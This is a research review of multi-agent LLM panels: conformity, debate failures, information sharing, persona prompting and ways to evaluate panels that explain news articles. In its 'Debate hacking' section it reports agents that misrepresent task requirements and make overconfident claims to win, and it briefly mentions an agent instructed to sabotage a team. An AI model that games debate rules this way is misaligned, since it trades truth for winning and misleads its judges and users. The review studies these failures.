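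The influence of a majority is easiest to see in logic puzzles where some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had three or four agents discuss one character at a time and tracked which agents changed their answers. Agents that began in a correct majority nearly always stayed correct, but those that began in an incorrect majority ended up correct 34.4% of the time with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 3.6% of the time with the smaller Flash-Lite.

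Debate raised the panel's accuracy from 17% to 69% on the smallest puzzles. The debates made the agents consider each character in turn, and a stronger model broke ties, so the gain may come as much from extra reasoning as from argument.

The cause of conformity is uncertain. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, suspect that it comes from companies training models to be agreeable, but they didn't compare models with and without that training. When Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for agreeing, the agents still abandoned right answers about as often as before, and sometimes more often.

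Conformity is also easy to overestimate, because copies of one model tend to agree even without discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the same setting, 81.7% of agents shared the leading answer after revising alone and 90.1% after debate, so the difference of about eight points is a better estimate of the effect of discussion. Agents in smaller groups also conform. On maths, Qwen agents adopted the common answer 69.4% of the time when they read two others and 73.4% when they read nine.

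Agents may rarely change their answers to questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three recent models discuss 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The amount of disagreement in the transcripts depended mostly on the requested tone. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet 92% to 97% of final answers matched the initial ones.

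In a panel that looks for comprehension gaps, a friendly farming agent may say that it understands a paragraph it would have questioned alone, and a hostile one may object to sentences that would confuse nobody. The number of objections in a transcript is therefore a poor measure of how hard the article is to understand.

### Debate hacking

Instructions can also reward agents for something other than accuracy. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that had to decide whether an AI-written answer contained a mistake. In competitive debate, each agent defended one side and a judge model decided. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents revised their views towards agreement. Competitive agents misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, while consensus-seeking agents mostly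 produced near-copies of each other's arguments. Chen and colleagues call both patterns *debate hacking*, because the agents pursue the goal set by the rules and neglect the truth.

Chen and colleagues use game theory to explain the competitive case. A debater gains the same from winning whether it is right or wrong, and arguing carries no penalty. If both debaters argue with equal conviction whatever the facts are, the judge can learn nothing from listening, so its best choice is to ignore them. Neither debater can then gain by arguing differently. This outcome is possible but not inevitable, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which competitive debate did inform the judge. Consensus fails because it filters out disagreements that might have changed the verdict.

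The alternative, *ColMAD*, prompts the two agents to work together for the judge. Each agent adds evidence that the other missed, concedes correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own case. Each agent must quote the source, and a program checks that the quotation matches word for word. Agents also state their confidence and debate only if their first verdicts differ.

The table gives averages over ten runs. The F2 score is like F1 but puts more weight on catching every mistake. The first model in each pair is also the judge.

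| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competition did badly in every case. Collaboration beat consensus-seeking by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and it beat the better single model in three of four pairs. However, F2 is a lenient score. If half the answers contained mistakes, a program that flagged every answer would score 83.3. This makes the size of the gains hard to interpret, but competition clearly hurt performance.

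A panel that explains news rarely has sides to defend, so consensus-seeking is the greater danger. Agents told to "reach a shared understanding of the article" can comply by repeating each other, which they can't do if they are told to add what the others missed. The quotation rule would also catch an agent that misreports the article, for example by saying that the carbon charge depends on the date of purchase.

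### Problem drift

Agents can also wander away from the question, which researchers call *problem drift*. Qian cites work by Becker and colleagues on how this happens in longer discussions. Wynn and colleagues saw accuracy fall over several rounds in many teams, but this doesn't prove drift, because accuracy also falls when agents copy a wrong answer. Telling the two apart requires reading the messages, which is how Tran and Kiela found drift in their chain of agents.

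Ouyang's World Bank discussion is a milder example, since it moved step by step from a lending plan to cybersecurity for small farms. The tariff discussion could shift in the same way, from the cost of certificates to the fairness of carbon pricing.

Drift is harder to notice in explanations than in quizzes, where a wrong answer can reveal it. In an explanation, it just gives the supplement an extra paragraph that few readers need. One possible safeguard is to require the synthesiser to cite the article sentence that prompted each question it answers.

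### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists study information sharing with *hidden-profile* tasks. Everyone in a group receives some common facts that favour a wrong choice, and each member also receives a fact that the others lack. Only the combined facts reveal the right choice. *Consilience* (2026), a study of communication between agents, cites a review of such experiments, in which groups spent more time on the facts everyone knew than on the private ones.

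In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents choose where a town's residents should evacuate to. They all know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts leave the driveway to North Hill as the only safe route.

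Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The 30.1% isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary panel misses something, because the tasks are deliberately hard. For most of them, the researchers kept only candidate tasks that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them.

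The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers changed how the agents communicated:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option for two rounds, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
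| Each agent's first message contains everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Just telling agents to share everything worked less well. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% with that instruction, compared with 73.3% for a single agent that had all the facts. Larger groups also gained less from discussion.

Agents that read the same news article have no private facts of this kind, but each has its own list of things it found unclear, which the others can't see unless the agent writes it out. MADES already makes agents record their doubts before they talk, and passing those lists on in full would copy the most successful arrangement in the table. If the agents look things up separately, they do have private facts, and the original hidden-profile problem returns. For example, a law agent that has read the regulation may never mention the one clause that settles the February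 delivery.

### Teams that compromise with their expert

When one agent shares a fact, the others may not use it. Pappu and colleagues asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Even when the prompt told all four agents who the expert was, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the expert's.

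The transcripts show how teams lost the expert's knowledge. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit should stay low on the list because the spacesuits control temperature. Another agent praised the argument and proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse when they compromised more and better when they deferred to the expert. An AI judge classified the messages, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with it 94% of the time. Compromising also protected teams from an agent instructed to sabotage them.

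These exercises used older, small models. Pappu and colleagues tested stronger models on five sets of exam and research-level questions and report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. The best member was chosen separately for each question, which requires knowing the answers. Compared with the best single model, teams were 0.5 to 2 points behind on four sets and 10.5 points behind on the fifth.

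Averaging the agents' views is especially harmful in an explanation. If the law agent bases the charge on the date of import and the finance agent assumes the date of purchase, a compromise is that "some earlier orders may be exempt", which doesn't tell the farmer which date applies. Deferring to one agent is better when it has more information, for example because only it has read the regulation.

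### Contradictions that never reach the writer

A disagreement can be lost before it reaches the synthesiser, even if no agent gives in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 contradictory figures in collections of legal documents and asked for a report on any problems. They compared two arrangements with about the same budget. In one, a single agent read the documents. In the other, several workers each read a part and reported to a lead agent, which wrote the report without seeing the documents.

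The workers found both halves of a contradiction 68.7% of the time, against 50.2% for the single agent, but the team's finished reports flagged fewer contradictions, 13.2% against 16.2%. Workers passed along both figures for only about a third of the pairs they had found. The team flagged 34.2% of contradictions when one worker had read both figures, against 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases, but only 10.0% against 18.9% when the figures had gone to different workers. Each worker's summary could be accurate and still omit the number that contradicted another worker's. The best result, 24.2%, came from letting the lead read documents itself and delegate only if it chose to.

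Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested the opposite policy of passing contradictions on. Three agents answered questions about long conversations using facts from a shared store. For each of 122 questions, the researchers added a false fact that contradicted the true one and had a later date. One version of the store passed on only the fact it ranked highest. The other passed on all the conflicting facts, along with who wrote each one and how much support it had.

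Passing on the conflict raised the F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, from 0.116 to 0.456. The number of questions answered with the false fact fell from 22 to 7. Both versions used about 11,500 tokens per question.

The size of the gain depends on the test. Every question had a planted contradiction, and the researchers had first raised the number of facts the store could search from 40 to 200. At the original limit, most of the contradictions never came up, and the gain on questions with a planted contradiction was 0.084. Putting the whole conversation into the prompt still gave the most accurate answers, but cost much more. A synthesiser can likewise read a news article together with every agent's notes. The lesson is that it should receive the agents' rival readings rather than a version they have already agreed on.

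### Remedies before and during the discussion

The cheapest protection is the one that improved accuracy for Kaesberg and colleagues: every agent writes a first draft before it sees another's. The Gauntlet system goes further and keeps its reviewers apart altogether. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared the effects of contact on what agents write. Three small models assessed how 20 economic events would affect inflation, under four rules:

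- With no interaction, each agent saw only its own earlier work.
- With within-round visibility, agents read what others had already written in the same round.
- With cross-round visibility, they read only the previous round.
- In the adaptive version of cross-round visibility, a judge model influenced the speaking order and silenced the lowest-ranked agent.

Agents that never saw one another's arguments had the most varied arguments. All three forms of debate reduced variety by 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting agents see what others had said in the same round produced the most replies to other agents, significantly more than the adaptive form, which produced the most agreement. The measure of variety counts only different words, so an agent that repeats a colleague's phrase while disagreeing with it also lowers the score.

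Initial variety helps when it brings a right answer or a real question into the discussion. In the logic puzzles, panels without a clear initial majority ended up more accurate, after allowing for puzzle size and the agents' starting accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports that combining a more diverse set of first answers with stated confidence beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions.

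Confidence helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that agents who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing agents one another's raw confidence scores. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, all the models were badly overconfident, and agents tended to side with the most confident agent, whose message came first. Confidence that a reader will understand a sentence is even harder to calibrate, because the agents never find out whether the reader understood it.

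Adding a contrarian agent is riskier. In the hidden-profile tests, adding one raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Questions that the agents settle among themselves

Discussion can also lead to explanations that leave out reasons the reader needs, which none of these accuracy tests can detect. Once agents have answered one another's questions well, they stop discussing them, but the reader still has those questions. For example, after the farming agent tells the finance agent why farmers can't buy less fertiliser, the agents all agree that the price rise will reach farmers and no longer ask why. A synthesiser that works from the final consensus could leave the reason out, although a reader with a background in finance would be as puzzled as the finance agent was at the start.

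The record of the first reading is therefore more valuable than the final agreement. A system can store each agent's initial questions in a list that later rounds may add to but not shorten, and mark each one as answered, disputed or open. Answered questions become explanations in the supplement. For disputed questions, such as a disagreement over who pays for the February delivery, the supplement can give both readings and explain what would decide between them. For open questions, such as how the World Bank will allocate its money, it can tell readers that the article doesn't answer them.

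## Tests of whether a role prompt creates an expert or a novice

A record of the agents' first questions is useful only if real readers have the same questions, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model. The farming agent learned as much finance as the finance agent, so when it asks why an import charge should raise the price of fertiliser, it is pretending to be confused. The finance agent may also be partly pretending to be an expert.

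### Four things a role can change

| What differs between the agents | Example for the farming agent | Does it add knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| The label | "You are a farmer" | No |
| What the agent attends to | An instruction to check dates, stocks and delivery terms | No |
| Documents or tools | A supply contract, or a search engine | Yes |
| The underlying model | A model from another company | Yes, where it learned things the other models didn't |

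System builders often change several of these four things at once. The memory stores in MADES, for example, changed the label and the agents' focus, but probably added little knowledge. Experiments that change only one are more informative, and most of them change the label.

### Expert labels and correct answers

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with four families of open models. The roles ranged from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend. No role gave significantly better results than the question alone, and some gave worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

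Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably, but methods for predicting the best role often did no better than a random pick. This would be expected if a role mostly changes answers at random, since at least one of 162 attempts at a question is likely to be right. Zheng and colleagues also found that telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") worked slightly better than telling it who it was.

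Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the expert label helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, improving on 37% of the sets when the label named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. Irrelevant details did more damage, with an added name or favourite colour cutting accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

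Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but with a mathematician's persona it miscounted the outcomes. Personas improved tone and formatting, and a "safety monitor" persona made models refuse more harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. On models trained to reason at length, almost any persona helped with reasoning and coding. An expert persona that matched the task was hardly better than a random one, so the gain probably came from the longer prompt.

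Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a role label improves an explanation. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The last column of the table shows the average of all six criteria for the 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation.

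| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity | Average on explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.44 |
| "You are an expert" in the field | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.33 |
| Detailed role that a model picked from 38 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.32 |

Expert roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and barely changed their accuracy. On questions that asked for advice, the detailed role scored slightly higher than no role, 4.40 to 4.38. Writing a supplement is more like answering the explanatory questions, where the plain prompt did best. However, a language model judged the answers, and its clarity ratings may differ from a farmer's.

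Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and ran each task with and without the role. An AI judge scored the answers for expert depth. With the role, scores rose in seven of the eight models, by 7.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and by nearly 20 for some Qwen models, while Claude's stayed level. Longer answers did not fully explain the gain. Three people who scored 100 of the pairs of answers largely agreed with the AI judge about depth.

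However, the role reduced the share of answers that met every explicit requirement, such as a word count or a forbidden word, by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Panels have such requirements too, so an expert agent that ignores the instruction to ask only about the article, or a synthesiser that is given a role and exceeds its word limit, could cancel out the benefit of more depth.

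In most models, answers written with a role also contained slightly more unsupported details. Ji and colleagues read 321 of one model's answers that contained such details, and the most common were invented or unsourced statistics and names of institutions. A reader is unlikely to notice an unsupported figure in a confident paragraph. The difference disappeared when they controlled for answer length, so the role seems to add unsupported details by making answers longer.

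### Expert personas in a discussion

A role label that doesn't improve one agent's answer could still improve a discussion by making the agents' contributions vary more. Becker tested this in 2024 with a system called MALLM. For each item, Llama 3 70B generated three expert personas, and three agents with those personas discussed the item until they agreed.

The discussions scored 60.8% to 62.9% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, compared with 56.9% for a single step-by-step answer, which used much less computation. They also did somewhat better on ethical questions. They did much worse on translation, scoring 24.9 to 30.0 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 36.6 for the single model.

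Becker then replaced one of the three experts with a neutral agent that wrote drafts. Performance fell on the reasoning and ethical questions, hardly changed on translation and rose on paraphrasing. The neutral agent had no say in the final decision, so this comparison can't separate the effect of losing a persona from the effect of losing a decision-maker. Still, the results suggest that personas matter more when a task allows for different points of view. Replacing the expert also made the wording of the paraphrases less varied.

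For the task of summarising a news article in one sentence, the model's most common persona was "journalist", followed by legal analyst, political analyst, legal expert and financial analyst. The prompt had asked for experts, and all ten of the most common personas were people who analyse or report events for a living. None was a reader affected by the news, such as a farmer who has to buy fertiliser. If a panel is meant to find gaps in comprehension, someone needs to specify the readers it serves, because a model that chooses its own panel may leave them out.

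Role labels also affected how much each agent wrote. Agents labelled as sports journalists averaged 46 tokens per message, and those labelled as legal experts averaged 28. In the summarising task, the other agents agreed slightly more with longer proposals, so agents in wordier roles may influence the final text more just because they write more.

### Changing the model behind each role

Giving the roles different models could add knowledge or judgement that a role label can't. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested this in their fact-checking study. Each claim came with evidence, usually eight passages. Some held answers that professional fact-checkers had found, and the rest belonged to other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

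A quotation counted only if a program found it in the packet and the auditor agreed with the proposing agent about which way it pointed, without knowing that agent's view. If no quotation passed both checks, the roles abstained, which counted as a verdict of "not enough information".

These rules made the roles cautious. With the same small model in every role, they reached a verdict on 166 claims and got 78% of those right, slightly better than the 75% the model got when it judged the claims alone. But they abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the model had judged correctly alone. Their total was therefore 164, against 186 for the model alone.

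They were more useful as a second opinion. Letting their verdicts replace the judge's corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 7 right ones wrong, a net gain of 9. This took about 21,000 tokens per claim. The vote of five readings did about as well with 18,700.

Pavlíček and colleagues then gave the roles different models: Qwen 9B, Qwen 27B, Gemma 31B and Nemotron 30B. The table shows how many of the 300 claims each arrangement got right. The judge in each row is the main model that proposed quotations.

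| Models that proposed quotations | Auditor | Roles alone | Judge alone | Judge with the roles' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 164 | 186 | 195 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 153 | 186 | 197 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 156 | 156 | 176 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 161 | 156 | 186 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 164 | 156 | 177 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | Gemma 31B | 161 | 156 | 176 |

The differences in the "roles alone" column are small enough to be due to chance. Which claims the roles got right depended mainly on the auditor. Changing the model that proposed quotations switched 8% to 10% of the claims between right and wrong, about as many as shuffling the passages did for the single judge. Changing the size of the auditor switched 19% to 20% of the claims. Nemotron got only 99 claims right as a judge, but it did no visible harm as the agent looking for counter-evidence, because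 the auditor could reject whatever it proposed.

The auditors also differed in strictness. One claim named two men who had been sentenced to eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B auditor accepted the claim, and the 27B and Gemma auditors didn't. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger models were following it more literally than the human fact-checkers had. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model, and a different prompt might have helped the larger ones.

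A stricter auditor helped when the packets held only passages from other claims. With the 9B model in every role, the agents still reached a verdict on 38 claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, they quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, and the 9B auditor accepted it as a refutation. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

Using a model from another company didn't make the verdicts independent either. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of those they gave the same wrong verdict. The largest gain, from 156 to 186, came from having the more decisive 9B model check the 27B model's quotations, but the 9B model also got 186 by itself.

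In a panel that explains news, the synthesiser is the role most like the auditor, because it selects which questions and answers reach the reader. A builder who can afford a better model for only one role should probably use it for the synthesiser, and choose the model by how well it does that job rather than by its size.

*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of which model plays each role. Before each debate, three models (Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Pixtral) each write a trial answer for every role. All three then score every trial answer, and the model with the highest average gets the role. On 448 graduate-level science questions, a debate with two opposed sides and a judge scored 54.2% with Claude in every role, 50.7% to 55.6% with models assigned at random, and 59.2% with the scoring method. When the roles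 were three different methods of reasoning, the debate scored 58.9% with Claude in every role, 53.6% to 60.3% with random assignment, and 66.3% with the scoring method.

Part of this gain may come from choosing good answers rather than from matching models to roles. With three models and three roles, the method produces 9 trial answers and 27 scores before the debate begins, a step missing from the arrangements it was compared with. In one example, a trial answer lost because its reasoning contained an error, so the winner brought a correct solution into the debate. Another example better supports matching, because a model that was supposed to oppose the first speaker agreed with it, and the scoring gave the role to a model that objected. Builders can run the same check on a panel by testing whether each model, when it plays a farmer, asks anything a finance expert wouldn't.

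### Models that pretend not to know

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models education levels from "uneducated" to "graduate-level". Accuracy often failed to rise with education, an early sign that models are poor at playing people who know less. Research on simulated pupils, which developers use to train teachers and test tutoring software, examines the problem more directly. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as "unknowing", because a model told to act like a beginner still reasons with methods the beginner hasn't learned.

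Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether a simulated pupil holds on to a misconception. Suppose a pupil thinks that 82 − 25 is 63, because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A teacher's explanation of borrowing should change the pupil's mind. Advice about a different mistake, or a bare "that's wrong", should do much less. Do and colleagues measured the difference with a *selective flip score*,

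*F*<sub>T</sub> − ½ (*F*<sub>M</sub> + *F*<sub>G</sub>),

where *F* is the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer. The subscripts stand for targeted feedback, misaligned feedback (about the wrong mistake) and generic feedback. A pupil who responds only to the right explanation scores 1, and one who responds equally to anything scores 0.

Seven models scored close to 0. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after advice about the wrong mistake and 73% when told only that its answer was wrong, for a score of 0.10. Asking the model to consider whether the feedback was relevant raised the score to 0.14. Any correction seems to prompt the model to stop playing a novice and solve the problem.

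The test is a little harsh. The prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer what the pupil believed. Real pupils might also find the right answer after hearing "that's wrong", and Do and colleagues defined the ideal score as 1 rather than measuring it in a classroom. Still, real pupils would hardly be as unaffected by what the teacher says as these models were.

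*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a profile of what it knew and which mistakes it should make. The researchers selected 130 transcripts that each contained at least one violation of the profile, so the study doesn't measure how often violations happen. In two of the three lessons, more than half of the violations consisted of knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had, and in the third, 36.5% did. In other violations, pupils recognised their own misconception or learned from the teacher when they were supposed to stay confused.

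The researchers then put GPT-5.3, the model behind two of the lessons, back into situations where it had shown too much knowledge. In the subtraction lesson, it showed too much again 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88% when it saw the whole conversation. In a science lesson, the figures were 22% and 37%. More capable models generally did better, but letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer made it slightly worse in conversations.

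This is another reason to collect a panel's questions before the agents talk. On its first reading, the farming agent has to ignore only what the model already knows. Once the finance agent has explained why importers can raise their prices, the farming agent has to ignore that explanation too.

An agent acting ignorant can go wrong in two ways. It may miss a real gap because the model fills it in automatically. For example, a model that knows how import charges work may read "from 1 January" as the date of import and overlook that a farmer would think of the date of purchase. The agent may also invent a gap that fits a stereotype. Ouyang's finance agent said it understood nothing about the other three fields, but a real financier who reads about farming loans every week would understand more than that. Likewise, a farmer may know more about fertiliser contracts than the model does.

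Some researchers are trying to build novices' ignorance into models. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of pupils who changed their minds only for a good reason, which raised the selective flip score by up to 0.56. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists many studies of models that learn to predict the mistakes pupils make in maths. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes an approach, still in development, in which a second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, then decides whether the first model may use that fact. To simulate newspaper readers, either approach needs data on what farmers, lawyers and financiers misunderstand.

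### Comparing a panel's gaps with real readers' gaps

A builder can collect such data to test the panel. For each of ten articles, the builder could recruit 15 farmers, 15 lawyers and 15 people who work in finance as readers. Each reader marks whatever is unclear. To reveal misunderstandings they didn't notice, readers also explain the article in their own words and answer a few practical questions, such as whether a farmer with a delivery due in February will pay more.

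Fifteen farmers are enough to find the common gaps. If a share *q* of all farmers has a certain gap, the chance that at least one of *n* farmers tested has it is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one farmer in five has the gap, this chance is 67% with five farmers and 96% with fifteen.

The panel then writes its own list of gaps for each kind of reader, before and after its discussion. A single model that has been told about the three kinds of reader also writes a list for each, using the same amount of computation and the same maximum number of items. Two people who don't know where each list came from decide which items match the readers' gaps.

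Two numbers summarise the result. *Coverage* is the share of the readers' gaps that the list contains, with each gap weighted by the number of readers who had it. If four gaps affected 12, 8, 4 and 1 of the farmers, a list containing the first and third has a coverage of 16/25, or 64%. *Precision* is the share of items on the list that at least one reader had. A panel can raise its coverage by listing every conceivable question, but this would lower its precision.

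Perfect coverage is unrealistic because people differ. To get a realistic target, the builder can split the farmers into two groups and check how well one group's gaps cover the other's.

The farming agent's list should also cover the farmers' gaps better than the lawyers'. If it covers both equally well, the label has produced a general critic rather than a farmer. The builder can then change one thing at a time, following the four rows of the first table, by adding instructions about what farmers look for, then giving the agent notes from interviews with farmers about earlier articles, then trying another model. The builder has to test each version on articles that the notes don't cover, or the agent could copy the farmers' answers.

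## Experts and AI judges rating the texts that panels write

A panel that finds the right gaps still has to write a text that people find useful. Ouyang's raters scored the MADES supplement higher than the plain one, but MADES also had better instructions and more computation, and its supplement was apparently longer. Other studies have compared panels with simpler systems on encyclopedia articles, reviews of scientific papers and summaries of medical research. They evaluated the texts with expert ratings, AI judges or automatic scores, and none tested readers' comprehension.

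### Articles written from simulated interviews

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, a Stanford system that researches a topic and writes an encyclopedia article about it. STORM reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on related topics and derives five perspectives from them. For the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one perspective might be an event planner's, who would ask about transport and the budget. STORM adds a "basic fact writer" so that the article covers the essentials.

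The model then conducts an interview of up to five questions from each perspective. It plays both a Wikipedia writer, who asks one question at a time, and an expert, who answers from web pages that a search engine finds. It drafts an outline from general knowledge, improves it using the interviews, and writes each section from the collected sources. The interviewers never read one another's interviews, so STORM is closer to independent experts with a synthesiser than to a discussion. STORM remains a standard point of comparison. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research overviews, ran it with three perspectives and up to three questions each.

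Shao and colleagues removed parts of STORM one at a time while keeping the total number of questions equal. The version without conversation generated all its questions at once, before it had any answers. The table shows how well each version's outline covered the section headings of the human-written Wikipedia article, and how many different sources each version collected per topic.

| Version | Headings covered, GPT-3.5 | Headings covered, GPT-4 | Sources |
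|---|---|---|---|
| Full STORM | 86.3% | 92.7% | 99.8 |
| Without perspectives | 84.5% | 92.4% | 54.4 |
| Without conversation | 78.0% | 88.8% | 39.6 |
| Model alone, without searching | 80.2% | 87.7% | – |

Follow-up questions improved the outline much more than perspectives did. Perspectives nearly doubled the number of sources but raised heading coverage by at most 1.8 points. With GPT-3.5, asking all the questions at once produced a worse outline than not searching.

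Each answer to a follow-up question brought in facts from the web, which the MADES agents lacked, so the next question could depend on something the model had not known. The result therefore supports searching, reading and searching again, which one model can do without any roles. The test covered only outlines and sources, so it doesn't show whether a reader would notice the difference in a finished article.

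Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared articles by STORM and another system on 20 topics, with two editors judging each pair. The other system also searched the web and wrote from an outline, but it used the topic and section titles as search terms instead of asking questions. The editors preferred STORM in 26 of 40 comparisons. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. They rated STORM's organisation 4.00 out of 7, against 3.25 for the other system, the only significant difference among five criteria. STORM scored 3.80 for verifiability, against 3.85.

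The editors' complaints are relevant to any synthesiser that works from a lot of material. STORM's articles sometimes connected unrelated facts, and seven of the ten editors said the articles sounded emotional or not neutral, a tone picked up from web sources. In a supplement to the tariff article, a synthesiser could likewise link the carbon charge to an unrelated rise in food prices because both appeared in the agents' notes. Checking each fact separately wouldn't catch this, because both facts could be true.

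### Two studies of paper reviews with opposite results

Reviewing scientific papers has become a common test for panels because human reviews exist for comparison. MARG, an early system published by D'Arcy and colleagues in 2024, gave different sections of a paper to different agents because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (Aggarwal, Chithra and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of MARG's comments were generic, compared with 60% for a single GPT-4 agent. These figures don't measure whether the comments were correct. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) summarises a less favourable result from the same work, in which the team received the single agent's task prompt and matched fewer of the human reviewers' comments, with slightly higher precision.

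In July 2026, two studies tested newer panels and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, expected them to win, and registered their plan in advance. The researchers behind 44 economics *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of earlier studies statistically, then ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each would be for improving it. One report came from a single pass by a leading model and the others from the debate tools. All three had the same length and template, and the researchers didn't know which was which.

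The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports without ties, these gaps imply average ranks of about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. Paper-workshop ranked below the single pass despite using roughly thirty times as many tokens.

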